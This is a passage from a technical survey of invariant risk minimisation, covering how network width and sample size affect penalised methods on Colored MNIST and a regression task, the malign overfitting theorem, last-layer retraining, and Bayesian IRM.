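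| REx | 46.1 | 55.6 | 60.2 | 62.8 | 64.2 | 61.0 |

On Colored MNIST, the oracle improves with width, and ERM mostly does too. The two penalised methods also improve at first, but IRMv1 peaks at 160 units and REx at 256, and both then get worse. A network of width 64 is already large enough to read the digits, since the oracle scores 72.6% at that size. The poor results of IRMv1 and REx at that width must therefore come from training with the penalty, which fits Zhou and colleagues' view that small networks are harder to optimise.

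The best width also depends on the task and the penalty. On Full Colored MNIST, REx gains 18 points between widths of 64 and 512, then loses 3 as the network widens further, so the widest network still does much better than the narrowest. These results don't suggest a fixed ratio of weights to images at which IRM starts to fail.

IRMv1's decline from 68.5% to 60.2% is only about twice as large as the difference between two papers' IRMv1 results for what should be nearly the same experiment. At a width of 390 with 50,000 images, Lin and colleagues report 67.5% for IRMv1 and 10.8% for ERM, while Zhou and colleagues report 63.2% and 22.4%. The effect is much clearer with 20,000 images, where Zhou and colleagues found that IRMv1 lost 27 points between widths of 160 and 640.

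### A noisy penalty without memorisation

Reducing the data does two things at once in these experiments. It makes the labels easier to memorise, and it makes each environment's penalty a noisier estimate of its true value. Lin and colleagues also ran a regression experiment in which memorisation is impossible, although they present it as further evidence of overfitting. The data follow

$$Y = \mathbf{1}^\top X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 = Y\,\mathbf{1} + \rho^e \cdot \text{noise}$$

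where $X_1$ holds two invariant features and $X_2$ two spurious ones. The noise scale $\rho^e$ is 0.5 and 1.0 in the two training environments and 9.9 in the test environment, where $X_2$ becomes nearly useless. A linear model with four features cannot fit even 500 noisy examples exactly. These are the mean squared errors on the test data:

| Training samples | 5,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
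| Oracle | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| IRMv1 | 2.15 | 4.31 | 8.76 | 13.75 |
| InvRat | 2.25 | 4.15 | 9.03 | 13.66 |
| REx | 5.55 | 8.65 | 15.40 | 15.12 |
| ERM | 28.40 | 27.22 | 30.32 | 28.66 |

The oracle's error barely changes, so 500 samples are enough to estimate the invariant relation. But the errors of all three penalised methods rise steeply.

The test noise is so large that small weights on $X_2$ produce large errors. If a model puts a weight of $b$ on each spurious feature and adjusts its other weights to compensate, its expected test error is about

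$$(1-2b)^2 + 196\,b^2$$

when the basic noise has a variance of 1, as the oracle's error suggests. Regression on the pooled training data gives $b \approx 0.38$ and an error of 28.5, close to what Lin and colleagues report for ERM. By the same formula, IRMv1's errors correspond to a weight of about 0.09 with 5,000 samples and 0.26 with 500. A small sample thus brings IRMv1 more than halfway back to ERM.

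As with the ideal shape rule on Colored MNIST, chance variation in the sample gives even the correct model a penalty. The expected penalty here is $8/n$ in an environment with $n$ examples. If the data are split equally, this is 0.0032 per environment with 5,000 samples and 0.032 with 500. The penalty weight of 10,000 raises these values to 32 and 320, while the correct model's loss is about 1. Training then moves away from the true coefficients towards others that happen to cancel the sample gradients, and some of those put weight on $X_2$.

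A theorem by Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, describes how much data it takes to control this error. They study a version of IRM that minimises the loss among models whose estimated penalty is below a threshold. For linear models, given sufficiently varied environments, every solution lies within a squared distance $\epsilon$ of the ideal one with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of samples exceeds

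$$\frac{16 L'^4}{\epsilon^2} \log\!\left( \frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta} \right)$$

$L'$ is a bound on the gradient of the loss and $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of models under consideration. Under this guarantee, halving the distance from the ideal solution takes 16 times as much data, and the amount of data needed grows logarithmically with $|\mathcal{H}|$. The formula gives a sufficient number of samples, so fewer may be enough. But it agrees with the experiments on the direction of both the data and model-size effects, and its proof does not involve memorising labels.

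The regression experiment therefore weakens the inference from the Colored MNIST results, because a fall in accuracy with less data does not by itself show that a network has memorised anything. Memorisation is still the more likely main cause on Colored MNIST, for two reasons. Accuracy also falls when the network gets wider and the data stay the same. The penalty also shrinks towards zero while the indicator stays high, whereas sampling noise alone would tend to give a shape-based network a larger penalty.

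### Earlier and independent studies

Lin, Lian and Zhang (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization on Deep Models*, had already compared two sizes of image network, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50. They used an earlier version of CifarMnist, with the same label noise and test correlation as the later one. With two training environments, the digit agreed with the label 99.9% and 80% of the time. With four, they added environments at 95% and 90%. EB and EC are their labels for two versions of InvRat:

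| Test accuracy (%) | ResNet-18, two environments | ResNet-50, two environments | ResNet-18, four environments | ResNet-50, four environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 39.5 ± 0.4 | 38.1 ± 0.8 | 35.7 ± 0.7 | 32.0 ± 2.1 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 ± 0.4 | 43.3 ± 12.5 | 53.6 ± 3.1 | 51.8 ± 4.9 |
| REx | 52.5 ± 2.2 | 51.1 ± 2.2 | 44.5 ± 1.7 | 37.6 ± 7.3 |
| InvRat-EB | 77.6 ± 2.0 | 68.5 ± 3.6 | 68.6 ± 9.4 | 36.8 ± 3.1 |
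| InvRat-EC | 75.8 ± 1.2 | 81.2 ± 1.3 | 73.4 ± 4.0 | 77.9 ± 4.2 |

IRMv1 scores 27 points lower on the larger network with two environments, though individual runs varied widely (standard deviation 12.5). With four environments it scores only 2 points lower. InvRat-EC does better on ResNet-50 in both settings, even though a memorising network makes its penalty vanish, as it does for the other methods. So a larger network does not always do worse, and how a method sets up its classifiers can matter more than network size.

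This earlier evidence is not independent, because Yong Lin and Tong Zhang co-wrote the 2021 study and both 2022 papers. The two 2022 papers also give identical CifarMnist results for ERM, IRMv1, REx and the oracle, down to the standard deviations, so they probably report the same runs. Results also vary considerably within this group of papers. IRMv1 on ResNet-18 scored 70.8% in 2021 but 51.3% on the 2022 version of the benchmark, in which the digit agrees with the label 70% of the time in the second environment, down from 80%. That change should have made the digit's instability easier to detect, so the drop of about 20 points probably comes from training settings. It is nearly as large as the drop from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50.

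Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, reached more optimistic conclusions, but they never varied the size of the network or the dataset. They used a width of 256, all 50,000 images and usually 500 training steps, which are conditions under which IRMv1 also does fairly well in the later papers. Three of their results still bear on overfitting:

- They divided the images among more environments, with colours that disagreed with the label 10% to 30% of the time. IRMv1 scored 70.1% with two environments and 68.4% with ten, which leaves 5,000 images in each. Lin and colleagues' run with 10,000 images also had about 5,000 per environment and scored 35.6%. The total number of images seems to matter more than the number per environment, as one would expect if memorisation is the main problem. But Choe and colleagues trained for a third as many steps and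 had a wider spread of colour correlations, so the comparison is loose.
- Without label noise, ERM scored 92.7% and IRMv1 91.0%, while a network trained on greyscale images scored 97.9%. Choe and colleagues suggest that the environments differed too little for IRMv1 to exploit when shape was such a strong signal. A vanishing penalty would also explain it, because IRMv1's training accuracy was 98.3% after 10,000 steps.
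- With two, five and ten classes, IRMv1's test accuracy fell from 67.6% to 62.0% and 58.6%, while the greyscale network stayed near 72%. IRMv1's training accuracy rose from 71.4% to 83.4%, which is above the 75% that shape can explain. The larger networks needed for more colours may have contributed, but Choe and colleagues suspect the way the penalty adds up over classes.

Two other groups did vary the amount of data. One of them, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, trained on four versions of Colored MNIST with between 1,000 and 60,000 images, ten times at each size. IRM beat ERM on the three versions where the relation between the whole image and the label changed across environments, and ERM did poorly on those at every size. On the version where colour and label were linked only through a hidden common cause, IRM's error was still 45%, barely better than guessing, and they suggest that IRM may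 need more data there.

In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, the other group (Dranker, He and Belinkov) trained BERT, a pre-trained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With an artificial spurious word added to the sentences, IRM matched or beat ERM at every dataset size, but its results became less stable as the data shrank. With naturally occurring biases, ERM did better when data were scarce. These results, from different authors and a different kind of task, support the finding that IRM needs a lot of data. Neither group varied network size, so the evidence on width comes only from the papers that Lin and Zhang co-wrote.

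## Can a model that fits its training data perfectly still be invariant?

*Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some problems no training rule can reliably find a model that fits every example and ignores the spurious feature. This result applies beyond invariance penalties, which cannot guide training once they have fallen to zero. The title contrasts with "benign overfitting", the common finding that a model can fit its training data perfectly and still do well on new data from the same distribution.

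### Two directions in many dimensions

Each example in their model is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, with a label $y$ that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability:

$$x = y\,\mu_c + y\,\theta\,\mu_s + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The core direction $\mu_c$, of length $r_c$, carries the invariant feature, and the perpendicular direction $\mu_s$, of length $r_s$, carries the spurious one. Environments differ only in $\theta$, a number between −1 and 1 that sets how the spurious feature relates to the label. It is 1 in the first training environment and $\theta_2$ in the second. The two environments supply $N_1$ and $N_2$ examples, $N$ in total. All the labels are correct, and there are more dimensions than examples.

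A linear classifier $w$ predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$. For a given $\theta$, its error rate is

$$\epsilon_\theta(w) = Q\!\left( \frac{w \cdot \mu_c + \theta\, (w \cdot \mu_s)}{\sigma \|w\|} \right)$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. The robust error is the highest error rate for any $\theta$ from −1 to 1. An invariant classifier is perpendicular to $\mu_s$, so its error rate does not depend on $\theta$. If a classifier relies on the spurious direction at least as much as on the core one, so that $w \cdot \mu_s \ge w \cdot \mu_c$, some value of $\theta$ brings the numerator down to zero or below. Its robust error is then at least 1/2, no better than a coin toss.

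Wald and colleagues also need a definition of a perfect fit. Zero training errors would be too weak, because anyone could turn any classifier into a perfect one by adding a special case for each training example. They require a positive normalised margin $\gamma$ instead:

$$\frac{y\,(w \cdot x)}{\|w\|} > \gamma \sqrt{\sigma^2 d} \quad \text{for every training example}$$

The square root is roughly the length of a typical example, so $\gamma$ is the distance from the decision boundary as a fraction of that length.

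### The theorem

Take any sample sizes above 65, any margin $\gamma$ up to $1/(4\sqrt{N})$, any target error $\epsilon$, and a $\theta_2$ that is not too negative. Wald and colleagues prove that there are values of $r_c$, $r_s$, $\sigma$ and $d$ for which each of these statements holds with a probability of at least 99%:

1. A two-phase algorithm learns a classifier with a robust error below $\epsilon$.
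2. The average of $y\,x$ over the training examples is a classifier that separates the data with a margin above $1/(4\sqrt{N})$.
3. If $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ point in random directions, any classifier learned from the data that separates them with margin $\gamma$ has a robust error of at least 1/2.

The third statement covers every training rule, including rules that use the environment each example came from. It is broader than the zero-loss argument, which concerns only what the IRM objective can distinguish, and it doesn't depend on label noise.

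In this model, a classifier can fit the training data perfectly and still be invariant. The classifier $w = \mu_c$ is invariant, and if the target error is below $1/(100N)$, it classifies all the training examples correctly with probability above 99%. But no rule can use the training data to distinguish it from other classifiers with similar or larger margins.

### Why a perfect fit brings in the spurious direction

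The proof splits $w$ into a weighted sum of the training examples and a part perpendicular to them all. The perpendicular part has no effect on predictions for the training data and barely affects predictions for new data. The training data contain no information about where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ point in the $d - N$ dimensions perpendicular to the examples, so any direction that a rule produces there will line up with them only by chance, to a degree of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. No rule can find $\mu_c$ because almost all of it lies in those dimensions.

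That leaves the weighted sum, $w = \sum_i \beta_i y_i x_i$. In high dimensions, the noise vectors of any two examples are nearly perpendicular. If we scale the data so that a typical example has length 1, and scale $w$ to length 1 too, the margin on example $i$ is roughly its weight $\beta_i$. A margin of $\gamma$ therefore requires every weight to be at least about $\gamma$, so each example from the first environment adds some of the spurious direction to the classifier.

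Suppose $\theta_2 = 0$, and let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the sums of the weights in the two environments. Then

$$\frac{w \cdot \mu_s}{w \cdot \mu_c} \approx \frac{r_s^2}{r_c^2} \cdot \frac{B_1}{B_1 + B_2}$$

The margin forces $B_1$ to be at least $N_1\gamma$. Because $w$ has length 1, $B_2$ can be at most about $\sqrt{N_2}$. The ratio is therefore at least 1, and the robust error at least 1/2, whenever

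$$\frac{r_s^2}{r_c^2} \ge 1 + \frac{\sqrt{N_2}}{N_1 \gamma}$$

The full proof solves for the smallest possible spurious weight under the margin constraint, which gives the same condition with a larger constant in front. With 800 and 100 examples and the largest margin the theorem allows, the right-hand side is 2.5.

### When does the theorem apply?

A second environment in which the spurious feature points the other way could cancel the contribution of the first. The theorem excludes this case by requiring $\theta_2 > -N_1\gamma/\sqrt{288N_2}$. For two environments of equal size and the largest allowed margin, this lower bound is about −0.01. Colored MNIST meets the condition, at least by analogy, because colour usually agrees with the label in both training environments.

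The signals must also be weak compared with the noise in each example, and the core signal usually has to be weaker than the spurious one. The two can be similar in strength for any $\theta_2$ if $N_2$ is below $N_1^2\gamma^2/288$. At the largest allowed margin, the first environment must then be about 4,600 times the size of the second. With more balanced environments, a smaller margin requires a weaker core signal. The theorem proves that perfect fitting rules out invariance on some problems, but not that these problems are typical.

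The random directions also matter, because if $\mu_c$ were fixed, a rule that always returned that vector would succeed without using the data. Real networks do start with some bias, since their architecture and any earlier training make some features easier to learn than others. Wald and colleagues mention architectures and data augmentation with built-in invariances, such as to shifting an image, as methods that work well in large models. These methods help only if someone knows the right invariance beforehand.

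### Which perfect fit does IRMv1 choose?

In an appendix, Wald and colleagues show that IRMv1 tends to favour classifiers with a large margin. This matters because the theorem would not count against IRMv1 if the method settled on a classifier with an extremely small margin. They take a linear IRMv1 objective, add a penalty on the size of the weights, and let that penalty shrink to zero. If the data are separable and the loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does, the direction of $w$ can converge only to a maximum-margin classifier.

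As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margin dominate both the loss and the IRMv1 penalty, and both fall exponentially as that margin increases. The classifier whose smallest margin is largest therefore ends up with the lowest objective for any value of $\lambda$. The same is true of ERM with the logistic loss, so IRMv1 and ERM select the same classifier from the same set of zero-loss solutions.

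This result describes the minimisers of the objective but does not show that gradient descent reaches them, which is harder to prove because the IRMv1 penalty is not convex. However, in simulations without the extra penalty, both IRMv1 and REx ended up very close to the maximum-margin classifier.

The main simulation used 800 examples with $\theta = 1$ and 100 with $\theta = 0$, a spurious signal twice as long as the core one, and 15 random seeds. Wald and colleagues compared ERM with five methods:

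- IRMv1
- REx
- MMD and CORAL, which make the distribution of features similar across environments
- GroupDRO, which minimises the loss in the worst environment

In low dimensions these methods had a much lower robust error than ERM. Above about 100 dimensions they began to fit the training data perfectly, and as the dimension grew further their robust accuracy approached that of ERM. IRMv1 became almost identical to ERM. MMD and CORAL also separated the data and failed, even though they did not maximise the margin.

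The simulation also suggests that the constants in the proof are very loose. For these sample sizes, the proof would guarantee failure only at about five trillion dimensions or more.

### The two-phase algorithm

The data in these problems do contain enough information to learn an invariant classifier. The algorithm in the first part of the theorem extracts it as follows:

1. Split each environment's data in half. On the first halves, average $y\,x$ in each environment separately, which gives two classifiers, $w_1$ and $w_2$.
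2. On the second halves, choose two numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and return $v_1 w_1 + v_2 w_2$. The choice maximises the average of $y$ times the score, under the constraint that examples with $y = 1$ receive the same average score in both environments. The larger of $|v_1|$ and $|v_2|$ has to be 1.

Apart from noise, $w_1$ is $\mu_c + \theta_1\mu_s$ and $w_2$ is $\mu_c + \theta_2\mu_s$. The combination is therefore

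$$(v_1 + v_2)\,\mu_c + (v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2)\,\mu_s$$

The average scores can match only if the second bracket is zero. With $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0.5$, for example, the solution is $v_1 = -0.5$ and $v_2 = 1$, which cancels the spurious direction and keeps half of the core one. The environments' values of $\theta$ must differ for this to work, and Wald and colleagues assume a gap of more than 0.1.

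The constraint acts on only two free numbers, so the second phase is no longer overparameterised. It also matters that the constraint is applied to the held-out halves, because on the first halves it would compare mostly memorised scores. In units where an example has length 1, $w_1$ gives each example in its own half an extra score of $2/N_1$ because that example is part of the average. In the regime of the proof, the squared length of each signal is at most $1/(64N)$, less than a hundredth of that extra score. In the simulation, which used the REx penalty in the second phase, the algorithm learned robust classifiers even in high dimensions.

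### The penalty on Waterbirds

Wald and colleagues also tested the idea on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the spurious feature. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on the wrong background, and 56 of those show a waterbird on land.

They passed the images through a fixed, pre-trained ResNet-18, expanded the output into between 50 and 2,500 random features, and trained a linear classifier on these features. They then measured how much the share of waterbirds the model missed differed between land and water backgrounds (the false-negative gap). The penalty, MinDiff, comes from work on fairness and discourages such differences.

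With fewer than about 1,000 features, the penalty reduced the gap. With about 1,000 or more, the classifier fitted the training data perfectly and the penalty no longer reduced the gap. In the two-phase method, adding the penalty reduced the gap by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

This supports the algorithm only modestly, because about four-fifths of the gap remained. The experiment used the whole training set in both phases, so it tested the benefit of fitting only two numbers, not the benefit of held-out data. It also did not test IRMv1 or REx.

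### Memorising as few examples as possible

The theorem builds on earlier work about ordinary training. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) divided the training images into groups by label and spurious feature, and weighted the loss so that each group counted equally. They then varied the model's size and measured the error on the worst group.

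On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, and gender was the spurious feature. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group. Networks large enough to fit all the training data misclassified more than 60% of it, although their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 random features. The lowest among models that fitted all the training data was 42.4%.

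Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to large models favouring solutions that memorise fewer examples. In a linear model with many pure-noise features, memorising an example requires extra weight on its noise. A classifier based on the spurious feature has to memorise only the exceptions, where that feature disagrees with the label, so its squared norm grows with the number of exceptions. A classifier based on a noisier core feature has to memorise a constant share of all the examples. Maximum-margin training picks the separator with the smallest norm, which is the one based on the spurious feature if exceptions are rare. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the worst-group error is at least 2/3 when at most one example in 2,001 is an exception and there are enough noise features.

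On Colored MNIST, a model that follows colour has fewer exceptions to memorise than one that follows shape. If neural networks are also biased towards solutions with fewer exceptions, that would help explain why training ends at a solution that uses colour when the penalty allows either colour or shape.

Weighting the groups equally doesn't change the maximum-margin classifier, but removing examples does. Sagawa and colleagues discarded images at random until every group was the same size as the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA. A large network trained on the remaining images had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as that of the small network trained on all the data.

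This does not contradict the malign overfitting theorem, even though a large network can easily fit the few images that remain. In a balanced set, the spurious feature agrees with the label as often as it disagrees, so the contributions to $\mu_s$ can cancel. The limit on $\theta_2$ excludes this case. However, balancing the groups requires knowing the spurious feature in advance, and IRM is meant for problems where that feature is unknown.

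### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a spurious feature may still have learned the invariant one. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had been pre-trained on ImageNet, which probably helped. On a coloured version of MNIST, they could recover the digit from the network's features even when the network misclassified every image in the worst group.

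Their method keeps the feature extractor trained with ERM, discards the classifier, and trains a new one on a small held-out set with groups of equal size. These are the worst-group accuracies in per cent. The last two datasets are for text tasks, judging how two sentences relate and detecting toxic comments.

| Dataset | ERM | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 |
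| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 |

Held-out data worked considerably better than reused training data. This fits the reasoning behind the two-phase algorithm, but later experiments suggest that most of the gain came from better balance between the groups. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found no improvement over ERM when the held-out set had the same group proportions as the training set. They had expected held-out data to help because a network's features would cluster by class only on the training data, but this clustering did not appear within the usual training time.

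Held-out data alone are therefore not enough, because the new classifier also needs some signal about which feature to avoid. The two-phase algorithm gets that signal from the environment labels. Automatic feature reweighting instead gives more weight to held-out examples on which the first model does badly, which Hill and colleagues found balances the groups indirectly. This would be hard to do with memorised training examples, since a network that fits them all does well on every one. None of these experiments applied an IRM penalty to the last layer, so they don't show whether it would work there.

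Retraining the last layer also has limits on less artificial data. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied it to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it could improve performance on the worst groups, but the model remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Nonlinear networks

Wald and colleagues expected their theorem to extend to nonlinear classifiers but left this to future work. Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 covers related cases but doesn't settle whether the theorem extends this way.

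LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a two-layer network trained on data whose label depends on whether two inputs differ. A third, spurious input usually equals the label. The network learns the third input first, and as its predictions become confident, the gradients it needs to learn the real rule shrink. If examples where the third input differs from the label become rare enough as the dimension grows, accuracy tends to 0% on those examples and to 100% on the rest. This happens even when there is enough data that the network would learn the real rule if the spurious input were absent.

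Training in this model has no invariance penalty and uses fresh examples at every step, so the network has nothing to memorise. The result shows that a nonlinear network can depend on a spurious feature for reasons other than overfitting. In simulations with more exceptions, the network eventually learned the real rule, in different neurons from those that had learned the spurious input.

A result on benign overfitting suggests how a nonlinear network might avoid the linear theorem's conclusion. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) proves that certain two-layer networks can fit noisy data exactly and still approach the best possible error on new data from the same distribution. The fitted function approaches a smooth regression plus narrow spikes at the training examples. These spikes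 closely resemble the special cases that Wald and colleagues ruled out with their margin condition.

If the smooth part were invariant, a network of this kind could memorise every label and remain nearly invariant away from the training points. But there is no reason to expect ordinary training to make the smooth part invariant, because a smooth regression on the pooled data would also use the spurious feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on such a feature can reduce the test loss when the test data come from the training distribution.

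## Does a Bayesian estimate of the penalty solve the problem?

Bayesian invariant risk minimisation (BIRM) computes the penalty from distributions over classifiers instead of from single classifiers. Lin and colleagues proposed it to stop the penalty from vanishing, and in their experiments it lost little accuracy even when they removed most of the training data. Two other groups later tested BIRM on full datasets and found much smaller benefits.

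### From one classifier to a distribution

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior $p_0(w)$, which is a distribution that gives each possible classifier $w$ a plausibility before anyone looks at the data. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the data $D$ to give the posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p_0(w)\, p(D \mid w)$$

The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that classifier $w$ assigns to the observed labels. Classifiers that predict these labels well become more plausible, and the posterior narrows as data accumulate.

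In the example of cows on grass, suppose the classifier is one number, the probability that an animal on grass is a cow. Its best value is 0.8 in one country and 0.9 in the other. With ten pictures from each country, the uncertainty in each value is about 0.1, so the two posteriors overlap heavily. With a thousand from each, it falls to about 0.01 and the posteriors separate. A single best estimate per country leaves out this uncertainty, which Lin and colleagues argue makes the ordinary IRM penalty unstable when data are scarce.

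BIRM uses one shared posterior $q$, based on the data from all training environments, and one posterior $q_e$ for each environment. All of them describe the classifier that sits on top of the current feature extractor $\Phi$. If $\Phi$ passes on only invariant features, every environment supports the same classifiers and the posteriors should nearly coincide. If the background gets through, they should differ. With $R^e$ as the negative log-likelihood, which is the cross-entropy loss in classification, the objective is

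$$\min_\Phi \sum_{e} \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[R^e(w\circ\Phi)\big] + \lambda\Big( \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[R^e(w\circ\Phi)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q_e}\big[R^e(w\circ\Phi)\big] \Big)$$

The term in large brackets is the increase in log-likelihood from using an environment's own posterior instead of the shared one. It is the InvRat penalty with a distribution in place of each classifier.

Exact posteriors are usually out of reach for neural networks, so BIRM relies on variational inference, which picks the best approximation from a simple family of distributions:

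$$q_e = \arg\max_{q'} \; \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q'}\big[\ln p(D^e \mid w, \Phi)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q' \,\|\, p_0)$$

The first term is higher when $q'$ fits the environment's data better. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $q'$ is from the prior and stops $q'$ from shrinking to a single classifier. The shared posterior maximises the sum of this expression over all environments. Lin and colleagues use Gaussian distributions in which each weight varies independently, with its own mean and spread. Their prior is a Gaussian centred on zero.

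### The algorithm

Each round of training runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of data from every environment and pass it through $\Phi$.
2. Update the shared posterior $q$, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$.
3. Derive each $q_e$ from $q$ by one gradient step on that environment's data.
4. Draw classifiers from $q$ and from each $q_e$ to estimate the objective.
5. Update $\Phi$ to lower it.

The third step saves most of the computation, because fitting every environment's posterior from scratch in each round would be slow. It moves only the mean:

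$$\mu_e = \mu + \eta\, \nabla_\mu\, \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[\ln p(D^e \mid w,\Phi)\big], \qquad \Sigma_e = \Sigma$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size, which the published version omits. The published version also has a minus sign where this one has a plus. Taken literally, the minus sign would move each environment's classifiers towards a worse fit, so the penalty would turn negative and training would reward features that differ between environments. The algorithm in Lin and colleagues' supplement refers to the formula without correcting the sign, and it minimises an objective that the paper defines as a maximum. Both errors disappear if "log-likelihood" means the negative log-likelihood, which is the loss. This is almost certainly the intended reading, because the paper describes the step as gradient descent and writes the sampled penalty in terms of losses.

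In the fourth step, each draw adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the mean, scaled by the spread $s$, so $w = \mu + s\epsilon$. This noise can be much larger than the penalty. In a large sample, the posterior narrows as fast as the total loss becomes more sharply curved, so a random draw raises the total loss by about $\tfrac12\epsilon^2$ per weight, whatever the sample size. With independent noise for $q$ and $q_e$, the estimated penalty contains the difference of two such terms, which has mean zero and variance 1. Averaging over $K$ draws divides the variance by $K$, but more data do not reduce it (Lin and colleagues' Proposition 3). The true penalty should be close to zero towards the end of training, so the estimate would then be mostly noise.

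BIRM avoids this by using the same $\epsilon$ for both draws, so the two terms cancel. According to Proposition 4, the variance then tends to zero as the sample grows, but the proof centres every posterior exactly on the true classifier. In a real sample, the centres miss it by about the width of the posteriors, so some variance remains. With two environments of equal size, the same approximation suggests that shared noise cuts the variance to about a third. This reduction is still useful. With 20,000 Colored MNIST images, BIRM scored 67.0% with shared noise and 63.9% without it.

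### What the noise does to the penalty

The one-step version has a simple relation to IRMv1. Let $\bar R^e(\mu)$ be the loss in environment $e$ averaged over noisy classifiers with mean $\mu$. The gradient step lowers this averaged loss, and to first order the penalty is the size of the drop:

$$\bar R^e(\mu) - \bar R^e\big(\mu - \eta \nabla \bar R^e(\mu)\big) \approx \eta\, \big\| \nabla \bar R^e(\mu) \big\|^2$$

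This is IRMv1's squared gradient, taken on the averaged loss instead of the loss of one classifier.

Lin and colleagues also describe a simpler implementation, in which the classifier is a single number with its mean fixed at 1 and its spread chosen by hand. Suppose the spread is a standard deviation of 0.5, and the network classifies every training example correctly with margin $m$, the log-odds it gives to the correct label. The averaged gradient then has the size $m\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(-mw)]$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Its square is the penalty:

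| Margin | Penalty without noise | Size of the averaged gradient | Penalty with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.072 | 0.28 | 0.078 |
| 5 | 0.0011 | 0.26 | 0.068 |
| 10 | 0.0000002 | 0.30 | 0.091 |
| 20 | practically zero | 0.49 | 0.24 |

At a margin of 10, a penalty weight of 10,000 now adds about 900 to the objective, compared with 0.002 before. Raising the margin further makes the penalty larger. This is because about 2.3% of the draws fall below zero, and a negative classifier reverses every prediction the network makes. These draws account for about 60% of the gradient at a margin of 10. The effect therefore depends heavily on the spread of the draws. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty at the same margin would be only 0.0000006.

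The ideal shape rule on Colored MNIST can still avoid the penalty by giving its predicted label a probability of 0.765 instead of 0.75, which makes the averaged gradient zero in both environments. The colour rule cannot avoid it, because its averaged gradient is about +0.10 in one environment and −0.10 in the other, slightly larger in magnitude than without noise. With the noise, memorisation is heavily penalised, so the penalty can favour shape over colour as usual.

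But the noise is not specific to colour. One network might rely on colour and another on shape, with each memorising the exceptions to its rule. If both fit every training label with a margin of 10, both receive the same penalty of 0.091. The calculation shows that the penalty now applies to confident networks, but not that it detects spurious features.

### Results in the original experiments

The gain was largest where IRMv1 had failed most badly. These are BIRM's test accuracies on Colored MNIST with a network of width 390, in per cent:

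| Training images | 50,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRM | 70.0 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 67.0 | 66.8 | 66.4 | 60.0 |
| Points above IRMv1 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 8.4 | 17.3 | 30.8 | 33.8 |
| Points below the oracle | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 4.1 |

With 10,000 images, BIRM's training accuracy was 66.7%, almost the same as its test accuracy, while IRMv1 reached 86.4% in training. BIRM's networks evidently memorised very little. The non-invariant indicator, which tracks how often colour changes a prediction, fell towards zero along with the penalty, which did not happen with the other methods. Accuracy was only slightly lower in wider networks, falling from 67.4% at a width of 64 to 63.5% at 1,024.

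Lin and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately with 20,000 images. Replacing the distributions with single classifiers reduced accuracy from 67.3% to 57.3%, which matches InvRat's score, as expected from the objective. The one-step approximation lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. They did not try noisy classifiers without the invariance penalty, so it is unclear whether the gain comes from a better penalty or from the general benefit of training with noise. They also do not report the spread they used or how they chose it, although the effect on the penalty depends on it.

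BIRM improved the regression experiment too. With 500 samples its test error was 3.86, compared with 13.75 for IRMv1 and 1.02 for the oracle. By the formula used earlier for this experiment, that corresponds to a weight of about 0.13 on each spurious feature, half of IRMv1's. The margin calculation doesn't explain this gain. If a noisy scalar classifier multiplies a prediction $f$, the average squared error is

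$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[(y - (\mu + s\epsilon) f)^2\big] = (y-\mu f)^2 + s^2 f^2$$

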